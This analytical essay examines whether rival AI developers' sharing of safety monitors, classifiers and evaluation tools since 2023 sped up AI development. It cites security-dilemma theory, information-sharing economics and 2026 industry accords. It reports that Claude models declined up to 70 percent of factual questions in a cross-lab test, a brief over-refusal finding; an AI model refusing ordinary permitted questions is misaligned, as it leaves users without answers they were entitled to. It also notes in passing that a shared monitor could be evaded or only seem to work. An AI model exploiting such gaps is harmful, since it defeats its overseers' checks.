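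AI developers could face the same difficulties. A can publish how its classifier works, and B can then train its own. But a monitor that reads a model's internal activity has to fit that model, so A and B might need to exchange details that both prefer to keep secret. B might also worry that A's monitor would send information back to A, or that A knows how to evade it. B can check for leaks by running the monitor on its own computers. Evasion is harder to rule out, because a trained classifier can have weaknesses that are difficult to find by inspection.

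Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the American locks as a precedent for sharing alignment techniques. They argue that no state benefits if a rival loses control of an AI system far more intelligent than people, so every state has reason to share a solution once it has one. They also expect other states to adopt a shared solution.

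The precedent is encouraging, but it does not rule out that safer technology changes plans. The locks made it easier for the United States to keep nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, much as a monitor can make it easier to release a model. But there is no sign that learning about the locks led the Soviet Union to build more weapons. A rival that already has thousands of weapons and intends to keep them has little to gain from a lock except safety. B is in a different position if it hasn't released its model mainly because it lacks a monitor.

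### What companies gain by sharing security information

Competing companies have long shared information about threats to their computer systems. In 1998 the US government encouraged industries to set up centres through which companies such as banks can warn one another about attacks. Economists soon asked whether competitors would share enough information.

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) studied firms that each choose how much to spend on protection. When firms share what they learn, each benefits from the others' spending and spends less itself. The firms may end up more or less secure than before, depending on how useful the shared information is, but each can reach its old level of security at a lower cost.

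An invented example illustrates the saving. Suppose a firm with protection worth x million dollars expects to lose 100/(1 + x) million dollars to attacks. A firm acting alone minimizes its total cost by spending $9 million on protection, which leaves an expected loss of $10 million and a total cost of $19 million. If two such firms share information, and each gets half the benefit of the other's spending, each spends $6 million and gets another $3 million worth of protection from its rival. Each firm is as well protected as before, but its total cost falls to $16 million.

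Each firm can do even better by free-riding, which means taking information without giving any. If A stops sharing but B does not, B must spend $9 million to protect itself. A gets $4.5 million worth of help from B, spends only $4.5 million and pays $14.5 million in total. If both firms free-ride, sharing ends and each pays $19 million again. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms need some additional incentive to keep sharing.

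Firms that share may still spend too little. In the example, both would be better off if each spent about $7.5 million instead of $6 million, which would cut each firm's total cost to about $15.7 million. Neither does so on its own, because it ignores the half of the benefit that goes to its rival. A developer that receives a monitor might similarly cut its own safety research.

Price competition can change these results. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) studied two firms that set prices for competing products. Better security makes customers more willing to buy, so the firms can charge more and have less reason to undercut each other. Sharing is therefore more valuable when customers see the two products as close substitutes, which suggests that close competitors may have the most to gain from it.

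The two models also differ on how sharing affects security spending. In Gordon and colleagues' model, a rival's information partly replaces a firm's own spending. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, sharing and spending reinforce each other because security attracts customers. Gal-Or and Ghose's result is more likely to apply to AI safeguards that customers notice, such as protection against leaks of their data, while Gordon and colleagues' result is more likely to apply to safeguards against rare disasters, which customers can't easily judge.

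Weaker price competition would not necessarily slow a capability race. If A and B stop undercutting each other's prices, they may try harder to win customers with more powerful models, and they will have more income to spend on building them.

### Where the military comparison holds

Secrecy can put companies in much the same position as rival states. States can count missile silos by satellite, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. A developer that can't see its rival's strongest model may prepare for the worst. American officials did so in the 1960s, when they worried that a Soviet missile network, the Tallinn system, could stop nuclear missiles. It turned out to be a defence against aircraft.

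Leaders can also fear falling behind more than the facts justify. Jervis stresses that they act on how vulnerable they feel, even if they are safer than they think. Most companies can survive in second place, but this won't reassure A's leaders if they believe that the first company to build a superhuman system will control the industry permanently. They may then see a monitor that saves B three months of work as a threat to A, even though it also protects A from accidents at B.

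Some safety tools could revive the original security dilemma between states. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence effective. Either would weaken the rival's ability to retaliate. Armed forces are unlikely to trust an AI system with such tasks unless it reliably follows orders, so a technique that makes AI follow orders more reliably could also make it a better weapon. A filter that blocks the public's requests for help with biological weapons would add much less to a rival's military power.

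States also have no court to appeal to if a rival misuses a shared tool. A company could require B to use its monitor only for agreed purposes, but a government that gives a rival an alignment technique can't easily find out whether the rival's armed forces are using it. The government could instead make further help conditional, as in the bargain that trades technology for restraint, but compliance would also be hard to check.

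### Is AI competition an arms race?

People who call AI development an arms race usually mean a race between the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for joining such a race before they argue against it. Its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every kind of mental work. The case rests on four assumptions:

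1. Developers could build AGI soon.
2. A state that controlled AGI when its rivals did not could dominate them completely.
3. A country's security depends on which state gains this power.
4. Another state is already racing to AGI or probably will.

These assumptions lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race although both would prefer that neither did. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

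Several influential people accept most of this reasoning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake. He wanted the United States to have a large lead, partly so that it could use some of that time to work on alignment. On this view, a shared tool that helps China catch up could leave the United States with less time for that work. The political scientist Graham Allison sees AI as central to an exceptionally fierce rivalry between the two countries. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan says the United States and its allies must win the race.

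Rendall and colleagues doubt that the governments of the United States and China are in such a race. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they note that the United States has allowed some exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. China also does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a race for lasting dominance came almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. They add that technology companies do much of the lobbying.

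This evidence is limited because a government might hide that it was racing. It also has little bearing on the companies, which could be racing one another even if China were not trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

Others object that the label misdescribes what the winner gets. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) that the competitors are more like a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully, but one person who runs may break the ice for all of them. The winner of an ordinary arms race can expect to be safer than the loser, but if the winner of an AI race loses control of its system, both sides may lose everything.

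This objection can change the best choice. Suppose the danger to the racer itself lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5, while the other payoffs stay the same. Each side now prefers to hold back if the other does, because 3 is more than 2.5, but still prefers to race if the other races, because 2 is more than 0. Jervis calls this game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Trust is enough to prevent a race in a stag hunt, but not in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. But a shared tool that made racing alone much safer could bring back the prisoner's dilemma, as a lower disaster probability did in the earlier payoff table.

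Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and point out that each side can influence what the other does. Calling AI development a race may itself influence the other side. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Jervis saw a similar danger in the nuclear competition, where having more missiles could bring political advantages simply because leaders believed it did.

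Rendall and colleagues think that sharing safety research could counter such beliefs by signalling a wish to cooperate. But software is so easy to copy that even a state determined to win could share a monitor. Sharing would be a more convincing signal if the state also accepted something a racing state would avoid, such as outside inspection of its most advanced models.

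## What AI developers have shared since 2023, and whether development sped up

Since 2023, rival AI developers have exchanged warnings about threats, tested each other's models and published safety tools for anyone to download. AI progress has also sped up, especially in 2026. But no public evidence shows that a shared safety tool sped up a rival's work. Developers and outside evaluators mostly credit other causes, such as more computing power and AI systems that help with AI research.

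### Exchanges among the leading companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founders called it "one vehicle for cross-organizational discussions and actions on AI safety and responsibility" in the Forum's *Our purpose*. The Forum is a non-profit, and representatives of the member companies sit on its board, according to its *Our mission*. The members therefore decide for themselves what to share. The Forum also created a $10 million fund for research on testing the most capable models, according to McKay's *Frontier Model Forum Announces New Executive Director*.

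In 2025 the Forum's members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses in models and safeguards, attempts to misuse models, and worrying new capabilities. Only members receive this information, and outsiders can't see how much members exchange. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* noted in July 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum.

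In 2026 some members began to exchange information about distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account may look ordinary. A company can spot the pattern more easily if it knows what a rival has already detected.

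Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing such signs of copying through the Forum, but that uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they exchanged. If this exchange works, it slows developers that rely on copying. It may also protect income that the three companies spend on their own capability research.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Each switched off some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

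Neither company had to hand over its tests or reveal an unreleased model. In late July, before the findings came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, so it evidently thought it could help a rival with safety without helping it build competing products.

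### Tools that anyone can download

Developers and governments have also published many tools, on quite different terms:

- Meta released Llama Guard, a classifier for requests and answers, in December 2023. Its licence forbade using it to improve other companies' language models, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, released Inspect in May 2024. Anyone may use or change this software for running evaluations.
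- Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, also for anyone to use or change. In Petri, one AI model holds test conversations with another, and a third model scores the results.
- OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard the same month under a similarly permissive licence. It is a monitor that reads a policy written by the developer and judges whether a piece of text breaks it.

Meta's largest rivals needed its permission to use Llama Guard, while the other three tools were open to everyone. Companies have shared less of the safeguards on their best models. Anthropic, for example, publicly described how its classifiers for weapons-related requests work but did not release the trained classifiers.

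Governments are trying to arrange more of this sharing. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and invites leading developers to help work out better ones. The institute does not intend to make the new practices compulsory.

### A planned standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a more ambitious proposal for a body that would test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. According to TechCentral, developers would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release, and later models would have to pass the tests before deployment in the United States.

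OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with other companies on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic planned to go ahead without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to the same article.

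Reports conflict on whether the Standards Authority for Frontier AI has launched, but the evidence suggests it had not by early December 2026. The September reports described a launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027 as a hope. On December 2, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a self-regulatory body among the ideas under discussion.

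The planned authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. It could help spread good evaluations, but its founders have not said what it could do to a company that fails one. It is patterned on FINRA, the body that polices US brokerage firms. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA works only because a government agency supervises it and Congress passed the laws it enforces.

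### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and let an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

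The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. This could lead to more sharing, but the Accord doesn't require any company to share tools with rivals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, argues that the Accord asked for little new because every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight.

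The accord's original text set no dates, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. All of these commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

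### Which measures limit speed

The Accord requires better controls, but a company can meet all its commitments while developing AI as fast as it likes. It also sets no minimum for safety spending, which in Gan's model made companies safer but also sped them up. The measures that affect speed come from individual companies or are only proposals.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on speed |
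|---|---|---|
| White House Accord and outside audits | Voluntary, with the first deadlines on December 31 | No limit |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | Could delay releases if companies must wait for test results |
| Anthropic's postponed training run | Start moved from November to January 2027 | Delays one model by at least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period | On trial | Keeps a new frontier model out of research on its successor for 14 days |
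| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period | No law yet | Would extend a similar wait to about 60 to 90 days for all leading developers |

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue during Anthropic's delay. The company may therefore recover some of the lost time. The article also reports that staff can still use a new model for safety and security research during the waiting period.

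A waiting period matters more when a company trains new models more often. If a company trains one every 12 weeks, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capability research for a sixth of the time. With a 90-day wait, the next model would arrive before the company could use the current one in that research. The company would have to train new models less often or rely on older ones.

The US government has also restricted releases directly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations.

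Some proposals would make the pace of AI development depend much more on safety tools. Amodei wants authorities to be able to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, OpenAI's leaders want developers to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Under such rules, a shared monitor could let a rival proceed sooner. The rules are meant to allow this if the monitor works at the new capability level, but it would be a serious mistake if the monitor only seemed to work.

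### Why companies share or withhold

Economists would call a published safety method a public good, because one developer can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Companies tend to produce too few such goods. For example, a project that costs $30 million and is worth $10 million to each of five developers is worthwhile for the group, but no developer would pay for it alone.

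Sharing a method that already exists is easier. A developer that has built a monitor for its own models has already spent the money, so it only has to consider the advantage it would give up and the work of helping others use the monitor. That may be why companies often publish general tests and filters but keep private the safeguards tuned to their best products.

Sharing can also improve a company's reputation, and Anthropic uses this to influence rivals, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is one chief executive's account of the company's own influence, but it describes a plausible way for safety practices to spread without any agreement.

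Some developers share for a different reason. According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, argues that broad access to AI provides more security than technological barriers do. A company that holds this view will see less reason to keep its safety tools or models to itself.

US antitrust law may make it easier for companies to share a safety tool that might speed up the race than to agree to slow the race down. The law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law, and giving a rival a safety monitor is fairly similar to such an exchange. An agreement between two developers to postpone their next models looks much more like an agreement between competitors to limit production.

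It is not entirely clear what competitors may legally share, even when the information is about safety. In December 2024 the antitrust authorities withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Companies may also hesitate because regulators doubt their motives. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has described the leading developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors through the cost of compliance. The FTC is also investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contain their models and disclose incidents, which could make the companies' lawyers wary of sharing details of failures.

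David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's proposed rules, which large companies could afford to follow more easily than start-ups. Freely shared tools would partly address this complaint, because smaller developers could meet the same standards at a lower cost. Those developers could then also compete more strongly with the companies that shared the tools.

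### What provocation would look like

If sharing a tool provoked a race, the recipient should change its plans after adopting the tool by more than the existing trend would predict, and the giver or another rival should then respond. A company can bring forward the release of a finished model within days and move staff within weeks. But a leading model takes months to train, and contracts for chips and data centres often cover years, so a rise in spending the week after a tool appears almost certainly has another cause.

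A rival's release soon after a tool appears is weak evidence by itself that the tool sped up development, because developers release models so often. In the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, said the time between model generations was "measured in weeks". Suppose a developer has four rivals, and each releases a major model every eight weeks on average, at random times. In the four weeks after the developer shares any tool, its rivals will release two models on average, and the probability of at least one release is 86 percent even if the tool has no effect.

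Better evidence that sharing safety tools speeds up development would resemble the evidence of how OpenAI reacted to a competitor's capabilities. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly declared a "code red" and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks. A leaked memo described the change of plan and the reason for it, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone. No similar memo about a shared safety tool has become public.

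### Restricted releases to defenders in 2026

The most promising case for the provocation claim began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic began a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Its partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI. They were to use the model only for defensive security work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. One week later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI planned to give access to thousands of vetted defenders, far more people than Anthropic.

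OpenAI could have brought an announcement forward within a week, but it could not have trained a new leading model in response in that time. Anthropic's announcement may have affected the date of OpenAI's announcement or the number of people OpenAI admitted to its programme for trusted defenders, but OpenAI had already started that programme in February, two months before Anthropic's announcement.

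Even if Anthropic did provoke OpenAI into hurrying, it is hard to tell whether sharing was the cause. When Anthropic shared access to a very capable model, it also revealed how capable the model was. That news might make a rival hurry, and would have given it the same reason to do so if Anthropic had announced the model without sharing it. OpenAI also copied Anthropic's restriction by releasing its own model only to vetted users. Later releases are even harder to interpret because the government intervened in June.

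### The 2025 tests and Anthropic's wider strategy

The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 are a weaker candidate for having sped up development. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, soon after the testing, but Altman had already said in June that it would probably arrive that summer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, but it was a modest update. The tests also covered only public models, which both companies could already compare. The results might have changed later training, especially where they revealed a fault, but neither company has said that they changed its schedule.

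The claim is also made more broadly, about Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry on safety while selling some of its most capable models. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and accepts that it works better for the leading company, although "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's rivals respond by copying its safety practices and racing towards superintelligence, and that the harm from racing outweighs the benefit of the copied practices if those practices are still inadequate.

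This is a serious objection to Anthropic's strategy, but a much weaker one to sharing tools. The acceleration that Amodei concedes is caused by a company being at the front. A company in second place could publish the same monitors, as Amodei also acknowledges, though perhaps with less influence on others. If Anthropic stopped publishing safety tools but kept its lead in capability, its rivals would have the same gap to close.

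The end of 2026 may provide a much better test. Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that both companies' leaders have cited their decisions to pause the testing or release of models that fell short of their safety standards. If one of these companies received a better monitor from a rival and soon afterwards released a model it had been holding back, outsiders would have a clear case of a tool speeding up a release. To show a race, they would still need evidence that another developer hurried in response.

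### Why progress sped up in 2026

The clearest measurements of faster progress concern stages of development that a monitor doesn't affect. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes a record of its base models' pretraining loss on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as developers use more computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

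A filter that checks requests after training can't reduce pretraining loss. At most, it could free money and staff for work that does. The timing is also evidence against sharing as the main cause of the acceleration. Llama Guard, Inspect, the Forum's agreement and Petri all appeared before the acceleration, in years when loss was falling slowly, and the exchange on copying and the restricted cyber releases came after it had begun. Sharing could still have had a delayed effect, and the data cover only one company.

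METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of this came from AI's own help. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. These accounts differ on when the acceleration began, partly because they use different measures.

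Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. In October 2026 the company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation. A month later, The News International reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, saw recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in its recent gains.

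Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI assistance could contribute a lot while only keeping progress on its old trend. The later statement also covers newer work, and an interview is a less careful source than an analysis of internal data. The disagreement leaves the relative importance of computing power and AI assistance uncertain, but neither statement attributes the gains to shared safety tools.

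That isn't strong evidence that sharing had no effect, since a small effect would be easy to overlook. If a monitor shared by another developer saved a company three weeks in a year, the company would progress about 6 percent faster. That gain would be hard to detect alongside a doubling from other causes, but small gains from many tools could add up to enough to matter.

Staff do move between safety and capability work, so shared safety tools could indirectly speed up capability work by freeing people to do it. In 2026, however, the known transfers at Anthropic were toward safety work. Mynavi News reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from training and model-serving teams, to safety and related work within a few months, and was moving more than 100 others. A shared tool might have made some of these transfers unnecessary, or it might have let the same people work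 on harder safety problems.

### What a study would need

No published study appears to isolate the effect of shared safety tools on the speed of AI development. The best evidence would come from companies' internal schedules. Researchers would need to know the release date a developer had planned for a model before receiving the tool, when it began using the tool, and whether it then changed its release date, staffing or use of computing power. They would also need comparable information from developers that did not receive the tool.

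Suppose developer B receives a monitor and shortens the time between its models from 20 weeks to 16, while developer C receives nothing and goes from 20 weeks to 18. Researchers usually treat C's change as the general trend and subtract it from B's, which leaves an effect of two weeks. But C may have sped up because B did. In that case, the monitor shortened B's interval by four weeks and indirectly shortened C's by two, and the subtraction removes the reaction the researchers wanted to find. Interviews and dated planning documents could help distinguish the two explanations.

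The small number of leading developers also makes a change in speed hard to detect. If the time between models averages 16 weeks and typically varies by about six weeks, researchers would need roughly 140 intervals with a shared tool and 140 without one to have a good chance of detecting a two-week change. Ten developers would take almost nine years to produce that many. Researchers could detect a larger effect sooner, as well as changes that happen more often, such as weekly shifts of staff or computing power.

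The Frontier Model Forum could make such a study easier by giving a new tool to randomly chosen members a few months before the others. The delay might be hard to justify for an urgent safeguard. Evaluators working inside the companies could collect the planning data at much lower cost. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But the auditors that the Accord's signatories are about to hire have a narrower task: checking whether each company's controls work.
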